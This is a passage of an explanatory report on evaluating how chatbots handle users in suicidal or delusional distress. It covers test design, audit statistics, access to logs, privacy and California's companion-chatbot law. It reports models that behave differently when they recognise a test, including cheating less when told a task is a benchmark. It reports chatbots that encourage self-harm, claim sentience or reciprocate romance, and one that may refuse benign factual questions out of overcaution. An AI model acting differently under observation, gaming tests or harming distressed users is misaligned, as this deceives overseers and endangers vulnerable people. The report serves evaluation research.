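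Failure rates can change even when the model stays the same. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour across four versions of GPT-5, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. They note that changes to the system prompt and other adjustments after launch may explain some of this. Users' habits also shift with the seasons, the news and new features.

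Testers need to record the date of each result and the most specific version of the chatbot they can identify. They also need to repeat the test on the same version, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a later change in results comes from an update or from ordinary variation between runs.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently than it would with a real user. This detection is called evaluation awareness.

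Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. The tests covered coding, mathematics, cheating and scheming, and none involved a user in distress. Most were easy to spot from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file with a particular name. A simulated user who writes like a person gives fewer such cues, so the 98.9 to 100 per cent figure may not apply to tests of distress.

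Spotting a test when asked is also different from considering whether it is a test unprompted. In the tests of cheating and scheming, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples, compared with 0.018 per cent in real conversations.

Newer models voice awareness of being tested more often. For the GPT-6 Astra system card, the outside testing group Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage in six test environments. Astra voiced awareness of a test in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning. At the highest level, Astra did so in 50.6 per cent. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about how it behaves in general. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a summary by Mowshowitz (2026), reports that OpenAI found still more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2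 Astra, released in November.

Anthropic's investigators use tools that read the model's internal states as well as examining what it writes, and a judge model scores each test conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post by cheema on the forum LessWrong, quotes results from the company's latest system card. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of audit conversations, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

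A small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes an experiment that gave Claude models a programming task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of attempts. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed (57 to 53 per cent). The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

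The evidence does not show how often a model identifies a conversation with a simulated suicidal user as a test, or how its behaviour changes when it does. The mental health section of the GPT-6 Astra card gives no figure for evaluation awareness, Anthropic's 43 per cent covers its audit as a whole, and the other experiments used coding, cybersecurity and similar tasks.

It is unclear whether a model will respond better or worse to a user in distress when it treats the conversation as a likely test. It may offer a crisis referral it would otherwise have left out, or it may treat the user as not at risk and play along with the story. OpenAI warns in general terms that good behaviour may not reflect the model's real tendencies, and that careless behaviour may occur because the model treats the setting as artificial.

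Suppose a chatbot fails in 5 per cent of conversations with real users and in 5 per cent of test conversations it believes are real, but recognises 40 per cent of test conversations as tests. If it fails in only 1 per cent of those it recognises, the test will show a failure rate of 3.4 per cent. If it treats them as fiction and fails in 10 per cent, the test will show 7 per cent.

What simulated users do, as well as how they write, can reveal that they aren't real people. In one conversation run by Kirgis and colleagues, the persona reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital while continuing to type. GPT-5 replied encouragingly throughout, so its answers don't show whether it had detected anything odd.

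### Long use and memory

The people in the worst reported cases talked to a chatbot for weeks or months. Tests are far shorter. SIM-VAIL stopped at ten exchanges, and Kirgis and colleagues stopped at 20. They also used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next, so they could not test memory. They suspect that memory helps reinforce delusions but have no data on this.

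Even within 20 turns, the result can depend on when the test stops. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had similar average scores for referring users to help, 0.81 and 0.85. GPT-4o's score peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's started low and rose until near the end. A five-turn test would have favoured GPT-4o, although GPT-5 did better in longer conversations.

A chatbot can also become less welcoming as a user discloses more. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors for suicide, one per message. The participants graded 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, a model that anyone can download. As the risk factors accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking. Because every message added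 a risk factor, either the longer conversation or the increasing risk could have caused the change. The researchers also tested only the model, in an app built for research, and consumer chatbots may behave differently.

OpenAI says its offline tests typically use very long conversations that contain bad replies from earlier models. Like Anthropic's hardest test, they measure how well a model recovers from another model's mistakes, not whether its own replies would have brought the conversation to the same point over several weeks.

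### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a tester holds 3,000 conversations and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how far above. If a chatbot fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of *n* independent conversations all going well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95 per cent level is the one that would give a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

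(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a test of 3,000 conversations finds no failures, the rule of three (three divided by the number of conversations) puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If 1.2 million people each had one conversation of the kind tested in a week, the result would be compatible with anywhere from zero to 1,200 failures. Lowering that limit to 120 would take 30,000 conversations without a failure. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound to about 0.16 per cent.

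Failures that graders miss raise the upper bound on the failure rate further. If a judge model misses half of all failures, a chatbot that passes all 3,000 test conversations could still have a failure rate as high as 0.2 per cent. The bound also applies only to the kinds of conversation tested, so passing every test with explicit disclosures of distress doesn't show how often the chatbot fails when users only hint at it.

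Small failure rates add up for people who use a chatbot every day. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent per conversation, someone who had one conversation a day for a year would have a 31 per cent chance of experiencing at least one failure, if each conversation carried the same independent risk. In practice, the risk is probably higher after a failure, because a chatbot with memory may repeat it.

### Repeated runs of the same persona

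The rule of three assumes that the conversations are independent, but in automated tests they rarely are. Repeated runs of one persona add less information than runs with new personas, as with DelusionEval's extra excerpts from the same person.

A standard formula estimates how much less. If each persona has *m* conversations, and the results within a persona have a correlation of *r* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are always the same), then:

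equivalent independent tests = total conversations ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With 30 personas, 100 runs each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so the 3,000 conversations are equivalent to about 275 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.1 to about 1.1 per cent. The table compares three ways to allocate the same 3,000 conversations, assuming the same correlation and no failures.

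| Design | Equivalent independent tests | Upper bound on failure rate | People a week, out of 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 personas, one run each | 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,200 |
| 300 personas, 10 runs each | about 1,580 | 0.19% | about 2,300 |
| 30 personas, 100 runs each | about 275 | 1.1% | about 13,100 |

Adding more runs barely helps the last design. With 1,000 runs for each of the 30 personas, the 30,000 conversations would provide only as much information as 297 independent ones, and further runs could never raise that figure above 300. Transluce's test had a better design, with 157 simulated users who each talked to a model variant about four times. At a correlation of 0.1, those roughly 628 conversations provide as much information as about 480 independent ones. If a variant never showed a behaviour in them, the upper bound on that behaviour's rate is roughly 0.6 per cent.

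The formula is an approximation. A tester who sees no failures cannot measure the correlation from the results, because every run came out the same, and has to estimate it from earlier tests or from a more common fault. Personas can also resemble one another because the same team wrote them or the same model played them, and the calculation for separate personas does not account for that similarity.

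Some researchers already allow for clustering. Kirgis and colleagues based their margins of error on 14 conversations per column instead of 280 replies. Judd and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for each therapist having graded many replies.

### What testers can do, and what only the company can supply

Testers can use the API to search widely for failures, then run a random sample of the same personas by hand in the app. Kirgis and colleagues had to copy 560 exchanges by hand for their 28 conversations in ChatGPT, so such a sample is slow but feasible for a funded group. They ask companies to offer an API that behaves as much like the chat interface as possible. Only the company can build one that includes the router, memory and crisis banners, and testers would still need some conversations in the app to check that the two match.

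To detect updates, testers can rerun a small fixed set of conversations at regular intervals, both on the current product and on an older model that should not have changed. They can publish the date, interface, subscription and settings with every result. They can't see changes to the system prompt, the filters or the router. A version number on each reply and a dated log of such changes would let outsiders match a result to a product, and continued access to old versions would let them recheck a disputed finding.

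Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with from outside. Testers could adapt peralice's experiment by running each persona twice, with and without a line identifying the conversation as a benchmark. If crisis referrals were more common with the line, ordinary users might be getting worse replies than tests suggest. If the referral rate stayed the same, the result would be ambiguous, because the model may have behaved as if it were being tested both times.

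Testers can also start from real conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The results correctly predicted which of two models would do better in real use 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Estimates of how often unwanted behaviour occurred were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when the researchers used OpenAI's recent private data. WildChat's users had agreed to make their chats public, so probably few of them were in crisis.

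OpenAI can examine the effect of test awareness more closely than outsiders can because it can read its models' full reasoning. In a simulation of coding work, it found 53 per cent fewer serious flags for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor. The reduction was about 57 per cent when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned being tested, so such cases did not explain the improvement. The same analysis of its mental health tests would largely show whether test awareness affects how the models respond to users in distress, although it would miss any awareness that does not appear in the written reasoning.

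To test long-term use, outside testers can keep accounts open for weeks and spend their budget on new personas instead of repeated runs. Only the company knows how long real conversations about distress last, how often the same people return and what memory carries over between conversations. The company also has far more conversations to examine, but a random sample of a million has only about a one-in-ten chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, so even the company has to search deliberately for the rarest and most serious cases.

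## Access to real conversations

A company can learn how its chatbot treats people in distress from the real conversations it holds, without having to simulate them. A conversation log is the stored record of a conversation, ideally with the time of each message, the model version and any safeguard that was triggered. Several authorities can compel a company to hand over information about its chatbot, but most of these powers yield documents and statistics. Outsiders get raw logs mainly through lawsuits and from users who donate their own chats.

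| Route | Raw conversations | Statistics | Documents or written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC study orders (US) | Not among the published topics | Yes | Yes |
| Investigative demands (US) | Possible | Yes | Yes, and testimony |
| AI Act (EU) | Not directly | Test results | Yes, and access to the model |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Possible in principle | Yes | Yes |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Possible after a child's death | Yes | Yes, and demonstrations |
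| Online Safety Act (Australia) | Not usually | Yes | Yes |
| Court discovery | Yes | Yes | Yes, and testimony |
| Donation by users | Yes | No | No |

### American orders and demands

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent study orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Anthropic. It issued them under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows wide-ranging studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose. The agency asked how each company tests and monitors its chatbot for harm before and after release, enforces its age limits, makes money from engagement and uses what people tell the chatbot. Its published list of topics does not include the conversations themselves. The study focuses on children and teenagers who use chatbots as companions, so it may reveal little about adults.

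The FTC had not published its report by early December 2026. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) in June that data was already arriving and that he expected to release the report "sometime next year". Such studies usually take about five years. Ferguson said he kept the list of companies short because he did not want the report to describe an industry that had since changed. One of the seven, Character Technologies, has already gone bankrupt. Even a prompt report may not let readers compare products, since the FTC's 2024 study of social media companies mostly described practices without naming which companies followed them.

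A civil investigative demand is a stronger tool. The FTC or a state attorney general can use one to compel documents, written answers and testimony while investigating a possible breach of the law. It could cover stored conversations relevant to the suspected breach. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported a broad FTC investigation in September, and Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that the agency was preparing requests for documents and executives' testimony. That investigation concerns AI safety in general, and the public will see little of what the FTC collects unless the agency brings a case.

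### Regulators in Europe, Britain and Australia

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand a developer's technical documents and test results, and it can evaluate the model itself. These powers let it run better versions of the tests that outsiders already run, but do not let it see what users wrote. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents, including deaths, so the Commission may receive accounts of individual cases.

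The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to allowing a log study, because approved researchers can request data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks such as harm to mental wellbeing. They can do this only for services that the European Commission has designated. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold of 45 million, but even if the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, it would be open to dispute whether researchers could request private conversations about suicide. Europe's data protection authorities have the most direct power, since they can demand any personal data they need for their work, but their job is to check whether a company handles data lawfully, not whether its chatbot helped someone.

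In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom can demand information under the Online Safety Act 2023, make a company demonstrate its systems and appoint an expert to report on them. After a child's death, a coroner can ask Ofcom to find out what the child saw and wrote on a service. As Parliament passed it, the act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with each other, so a chatbot that does neither could fall outside it. Australia's eSafety Commissioner can make companies report on how they meet the government's safety expectations. In October 2025 it sent such notices to four companion chatbot companies, including Character Technologies. Companies respond with answers and figures, which the commissioner can summarise in public.

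### Lawsuits and donated chats

Discovery in a lawsuit can produce the full record, but product liability cases usually involve one user's conversations. Courts can order much broader disclosure. In a copyright case in November 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give The New York Times and other plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The plaintiffs wanted to find copied articles, and a protective order limits who may read the logs, so nobody can use them to study distress.

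Users can export their own chat history and send it to a researcher without a court order. The export contains the messages but none of the company's internal safety records.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much researchers can learn from real conversations. The Stanford-led team collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and whose logs showed signs of delusion. Users or their relatives uploaded some of the logs through a survey. The rest came from the Human Line Project, which removed identifying details before the researchers saw the logs. Some participants had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months, far more than the simulated tests cover.

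A language model marked each message for 28 features, such as a user's suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to be conscious. The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2 per cent of their messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Someone already attached to a chatbot might both express romantic interest and stay longer, so this does not prove that romance kept people talking.

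Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots acknowledged the user's feelings after 66 per cent of them, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56 per cent, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10 per cent. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases and discouraged them in 17 per cent, according to the team's chart. One passage in the paper gives 17 per cent as the rate of encouragement, probably by mistake.

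Two researchers read every message that the model had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of 133 violent ones, so the model's unchecked count of violent messages was 62 per cent higher than the confirmed count. They could not read all the unmarked messages, and they had set a strict threshold to limit false alarms, so the true counts may be higher than the confirmed ones.

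The study shows how delusional spirals unfold but, like other collections of volunteers' accounts, cannot show how common they are. The researchers also could not identify the model that nine of the participants had used. The companies' logs would fill both gaps. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases as well as confirmed ones, with independent researchers through secure repositories.

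Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project, told Mills Rodrigo that only about 5 per cent of the delusional conversations donated to the project began with someone seeking therapy. A company that audited only conversations labelled as mental health support from the start would miss most cases like these.

### An audit of 20,000 conversations

A company can draw a random sample of its users' conversations instead of relying on volunteers who come forward with something to report. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Simulations* with Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. Four of the six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot. Users had opted in to research, and an ethics board at New York University approved the study.

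Ash has two layers of protection. The conversational model can give crisis resources itself, and a separate classifier scans the user's messages and can show a banner. To find cases the classifier had missed, the team ran a judge model over every sampled conversation four times. Psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
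|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge runs, out of four, needed for a flag | 1 | 3 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Suicide or self-harm risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Risk confirmed, but no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed 80 conversations with real risk, but the conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-harm, not suicide. In one, the user only used an abbreviation in the last message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but named no hotline. In the third, Ash calmed the user's urge without giving resources, and the user later left a grateful comment. The team regards these as edge cases, which is reasonable for at least the last two.

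The reported failure rate of 0.38 per cent comes from three misses among the 800 flagged sessions. Stamatis and colleagues call this a lower bound because nobody read the 19,200 sessions that the judge had not flagged. If one in a thousand of those contained a risk that Ash failed to act on, there would be about 19 more misses. Under the stricter rule in December, the psychologists did not see conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice. The fall from three misses to none may therefore reflect a narrower search as well as a better product.

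The denominator also makes the rate look low, because many of the 800 flagged sessions involved no risk. The psychologists read 344 of them and found no risk in 264. They did not read the other 456, which the classifier had already caught. If all 456 involved real risk, Ash missed 3 of 536 people at risk, or 0.56 per cent. If none did, it missed 3 of 80, or 3.75 per cent. The rate for flagged users who were really at risk lies between these two figures, which exclude anyone the judge overlooked.

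The team also ran Ash and three GPT-5 models through four published test sets, and found far more failures than in real use. On questions from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Ash gave harmful answers about suicide and self-harm 0.4 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent of the time after a follow-up that gave an innocent-sounding reason for asking. In the audit, Ash failed to offer crisis resources in only 0.015 per cent of all conversations.

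These percentages measure different things. Nearly all the test questions were about dangerous subjects, while most real conversations were not. The tests also ran the conversational model without the classifier and its banner. The tests checked for harmful content, while the audit checked for missing crisis resources. A reply that combined a hotline number with harmful help, like those Transluce found, would therefore fail the tests but pass the audit.

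One result may point to excessive caution. Ash directly answered only about 5 per cent of the lowest-risk questions in the RAND set, which ask for facts such as national suicide statistics. The GPT-5 models answered all of them. The audit did not measure false alarms, so it can't show whether real users met the same reluctance.

### How to estimate the missed cases

Imagine an audit that covers one million conversations with a general chatbot. The company's detector flags 6,000 of them. Reviewers read a random 500 of the flagged ones and find real risk in 20 per cent, which implies about 1,200 cases among all 6,000. They then read 5,000 of the 994,000 unflagged conversations and find two people at risk:

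missed cases ≈ 2 ÷ 5,000 × 994,000 ≈ 398

detection rate ≈ 1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 398) ≈ 75%

The 75 per cent estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only two cases found in 5,000 conversations. At the usual 95 per cent level, that finding is compatible with anything from about 48 to about 1,435 missed cases in the full set, so the detector could be catching as many as 96 per cent of people at risk or as few as 46 per cent. Uncertainty about the flagged group matters far less. If that group contained 990 or 1,410 true cases instead of 1,200, the estimate would be 71 or 78 per cent.

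Reading more unflagged conversations narrows the range but takes reviewers more time. The table assumes that reviewers keep finding cases at the same rate and spend five minutes on each conversation.

| Unflagged conversations read | Cases found | Plausible detection rate | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 | 46% to 96% | about 420 hours |
| 20,000 | 8 | 61% to 87% | about 1,700 hours |
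| 50,000 | 20 | 66% to 83% | about 4,200 hours |

A second detector could save much of that reading. If it found 1,000 real cases in the same million conversations, and the company's detector had caught 900 of them, the estimated catch rate for the company's detector would be 90 per cent. This estimate is accurate only if the two detectors miss cases independently, and both will probably miss people who hint at suicide without naming it. Slingshot's use of a judge model to check its classifier has the same weakness. Finding cases that every detector misses requires a random sample of conversations.

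Missed cases can also distort the measured rate of bad replies. Suppose the chatbot replies badly to 5 per cent of the 1,200 people at risk whom the detector caught and to 30 per cent of the 398 it missed. Its failure rate for everyone at risk is then about 11 per cent, but a company that graded only the flagged conversations would report 5 per cent. Two missed cases are far too few to estimate the failure rate among the people the detector missed, so the audit would also need a larger sample or a deliberate search for more missed cases.

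One mistaken verdict among the 5,000 unflagged conversations would change the estimate of missed cases by half, so at least two clinicians should check every positive. They should read flagged and unflagged conversations in mixed order, without knowing which is which. The outsiders, not the company, should pick the conversations at random from a complete list. They should sample by user as well as by conversation, because one person in a long crisis can account for many conversations.

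### The privacy objection

Some people confide in a chatbot because they expect no human to read what they write. An audit of their conversations violates that expectation when they are most vulnerable, and it mostly benefits other people.

Asking for consent helps, but it can distort the sample by leaving out people who discuss suicide, as it may in OpenAI's forecasts. Someone in a psychotic episode may be unable to weigh the request, and the parents, partners and friends who appear in a conversation are never asked. American research rules let an ethics board waive consent when the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable, but a board may well decide that reading conversations about suicide poses more than minimal risk. A company could at least publish how often its detector flags conversations among users who opt in and among those who don't. A large gap would show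 that results from volunteers don't apply to everyone.

Removing names does not make a conversation anonymous. In 2006 AOL released the search records of about 650,000 people with numbers in place of names, and reporters from The New York Times soon traced one set to a woman in Georgia. A long conversation about a divorce, an illness and a job in a small town would be easier to trace than a list of searches.

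Audits can also conflict with deletion. European law gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, and many users delete chats that they regret. In the copyright case, a 2025 court order required OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, an obligation that ended that September. An audit should not need such an order, because reviewers can draw a new sample every week, record their verdicts and let the text be deleted on its normal schedule. However, nobody can recheck a verdict once the text is gone, so disputed cases need a second reading quickly.

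Auditing could also deter people from seeking help. One user Tang and colleagues interviewed avoided crisis lines because they feared a police visit, and someone like that might stop confiding in a chatbot too. A company could test this by telling a random group of users about the audit and checking whether they disclose distress less often than other users. If disclosures fell sharply, the audit might do more harm than the failures it found.

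### Ways to look without taking the logs away

Outside clinicians can grade real conversations inside the company's systems, on machines that prevent copying, and leave with only their grades. This is the strongest check on how the chatbot replies, because the clinicians see the conversations in full. But the company controls the building, the software and who is invited, so the agreement has to let the clinicians choose the sample and publish without the company's approval.

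Alternatively, outsiders can write a query, have the company run it on all its logs and receive only totals. Totals can still expose people, because someone who asks how many users in a town were at risk, then asks again with one age group left out, can subtract to get the count for that group, which may include only a few people. The company can withhold totals for small groups and add random noise to each total it reports. Noise of about ten cases would barely affect a count of 1,200 but would make a count of two useless.

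A query also requires outsiders to trust the company's labels and its claim that it searched everything. Testers could check this by holding a few dozen of their own conversations, with known contents and dates, and seeing whether the query counts them. The patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce were similar totals, without such a check.

Redaction software can replace names, addresses and employers before anyone reads a conversation. It misses some details and removes others, such as the user's age or country, that a clinician needs to judge whether a hotline was the right one. Software could keep these in a broader form, such as "under 18" or "Canada".

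The simplest way to limit the intrusion is to read a small sample. In the audit above, reviewers read 5,500 conversations out of a million, or 0.55 per cent. Narrowing the estimated detection rate to between 66 and 83 per cent would mean reading about nine times as many, which would intrude on more people's privacy. A sensible audit would begin with totals and a small sample, and read more only if the result would change what the company has to do.

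### Who keeps the logs

Any safeguard can fail if ownership of the logs changes. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the planned sale covered private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, along with IP addresses, location data and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. Those scores would be central evidence in an audit of the company's safeguards, but they are also among the most damaging things a stranger could learn about someone.

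Character Technologies chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder in the sale of Character.ai one day after the LLC was formed. The contract they signed in November required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without users' further consent, and the seller's representations about privacy expired at closing, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected that users had been promised their data would not be sold. The court has ordered that an independent privacy expert review any sale of user data, according to a statement from North Carolina's attorney general quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

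The terms had changed by the time the auction ended. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs as the winner with a bid of more than $32 million. It rejected reports of a sale to a data buyer, saying the new owner would keep the platform running and chat histories would transfer so users could keep their accounts. It also said the accounts and data of users under 18 would not transfer. The sale still needs the court's approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

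Leaving out the under-18 accounts protects many children, but perhaps not all. A child who registered with a false age may count as an adult, and so may someone who wrote to a chatbot at 15 and has since turned 18. The attorneys general had asked the court to protect chats that people wrote as minors, even if those people are now adults. The announcement also leaves open what will happen to the excluded records. Destroying them would protect the children's privacy but remove most of the evidence of how Character.AI treated children in distress.

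An audit agreement therefore has to specify, before anyone reads a conversation, where copies may be kept, when they must be deleted, and whether the terms bind a future owner. Outside researchers in the United States can also apply to the National Institutes of Health for a certificate of confidentiality, which protects identifiable research data from most court demands. The certificate covers the researchers' copies but not the company's, so a court could still order the company to hand over the same conversations.

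## State laws on companion chatbots

A statute can require a company to produce evidence on a fixed schedule, even if no one has sued it. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted 12 American states that had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. All 12 require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. Outsiders can't tell whether a protocol works just because it exists, so it matters what else each law requires a company to publish, report or open to inspection.

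### Whom California's SB 243 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. It exempts bots used only for customer service, business operations, technical help and similar work, as well as some video game characters and voice-controlled speakers.

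The act doesn't name general assistants such as ChatGPT, but it probably covers them, because people use ChatGPT for much more than the exempt purposes and it can remember earlier conversations. While the bill was pending, a coalition of trade groups led by TechNet objected that the definition covered general-purpose models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered in its July 2025 analysis, *SB 243*, that including them was "essential" because people form intense attachments to them too. The legislature later added exemptions but kept the core of the definition. A company could still argue in court that its assistant does not meet anyone's "social needs", which the act does not define.

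### What SB 243 makes companies disclose

The act bars a company from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a crisis referral for anyone, adult or child, who expresses suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish "details" of the protocol online. Testers can then check whether the chatbot behaves as the published details describe. But the act doesn't set a minimum level of detail, so a protocol like Anthropic's, which contains no thresholds or error rates, may well comply.

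From 1 July 2027, companies must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data on its website. The only figure in the report is the number of crisis referral notifications the company issued in the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. The rest of the report describes the company's protocols. Under the act, the report may include "only" these items, so a company that wanted to disclose how many cases its detector misses would have to do so elsewhere.

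The act also requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but, as Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* points out, doesn't specify those methods. Clinicians usually measure suicidal thoughts by asking a person a validated set of questions, whereas a chatbot's classifier infers them from what the person writes. A company could cite research on either approach. It doesn't have to report the resulting measurement, so outsiders can't check the method against its results.

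SB 243 lets anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation sue for an injunction, legal fees and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A plaintiff could obtain internal records through discovery, but only after someone has been hurt. A tester who only posed as a user may struggle to show an injury. The housing testers in *Havens Realty* could sue because the Fair Housing Act gave everyone a right to truthful information about vacancies, but SB 243 contains no equivalent right.

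### The audits and counts that the legislature removed

An earlier draft of the bill would have given outsiders more information. The version of 3 July 2025 required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users' messages and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject. It also required regular audits by an independent third party, with a public summary of the results. *SB 243*, a floor analysis by Bennett (2025), records that by 4 September the bill no longer required audits and a count of referrals had replaced both earlier counts.

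The legislative analyses give no reason for the change, but they record the industry's objections to the original provisions. TechNet's coalition, which included the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models "without a significant risk reduction or benefit to users". The committee replied in its analysis that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already detected self-harm and directed users to help, so they presumably knew how often their systems flagged self-harm. It added that audits would keep companies from "grading their own homework".

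Bennett's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 243* (2025), described the health department's cost of collecting and publishing the original counts as minor and said existing staff could do the work. The companies' costs are therefore the only recorded objection to the audits and counts, though nothing in the analyses shows that this objection persuaded the bill's authors.

### Why a referral count proves little

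A count of referrals doesn't show how many people needed a referral. In the invented cases below, three companies report the same number despite very different performance, and a fourth reports a far larger number because it shows every user a banner.

| Company's approach | Users who disclosed suicidal thoughts | Referrals reported | Referrals that reached those users | Share of those users who got one |
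|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector catches most disclosures | 12,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 83% |
| Detector misses most disclosures | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| Detector raises many false alarms | 12,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 33% |
| Banner for every user | 12,000 | 5,000,000 | 12,000 | 100% |

The last company would look the most diligent, although only about one in 417 of its banners reached someone who had disclosed suicidal thoughts. Users who see a hotline number every time they open the app may also stop noticing it.

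Companies could also count referrals differently. The act doesn't specify whether a hotline number in the chatbot's own reply is a "notification" or whether only a separate banner qualifies, or whether to count referrals worldwide or only in California. The count could also depend on how often a chatbot repeats a referral. In the test by Nepal and colleagues, a simulated user declined help up to ten times, so a chatbot that repeated the hotline in every reply could have issued 11 referrals in a conversation where another issued one.

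A low referral count can still be revealing, because a company cannot have referred more people than the number of referrals it issued. OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million users a week with signs of suicidal intent comes to about 62 million cases a year, if each person is counted once for every week they show such signs. If OpenAI reported 5 million referrals worldwide, at most 8 per cent of those cases could have led to one. Either the estimate would be far too high or most of those cases would have led to no referral. A high count would not show whether the users with signs of suicidal intent had received referrals.

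Restoring the count of detected cases would expose a company that detected suicidal thoughts and then failed to refer the user, but not one that failed to detect them. The company in the table that missed nine disclosures out of ten would report 10,000 detections and 10,000 referrals, and its record would look perfect. To find the other 90,000 disclosures, auditors would have to read conversations the detector had not flagged, and the July draft required them to check only compliance with the bill. The draft also included a count, later dropped, of the times the chatbot raised suicide itself. That count would have pointed more directly to possible failures, although a chatbot that asks a worried user about suicide may be doing the right thing.

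### California's second attempt at audits

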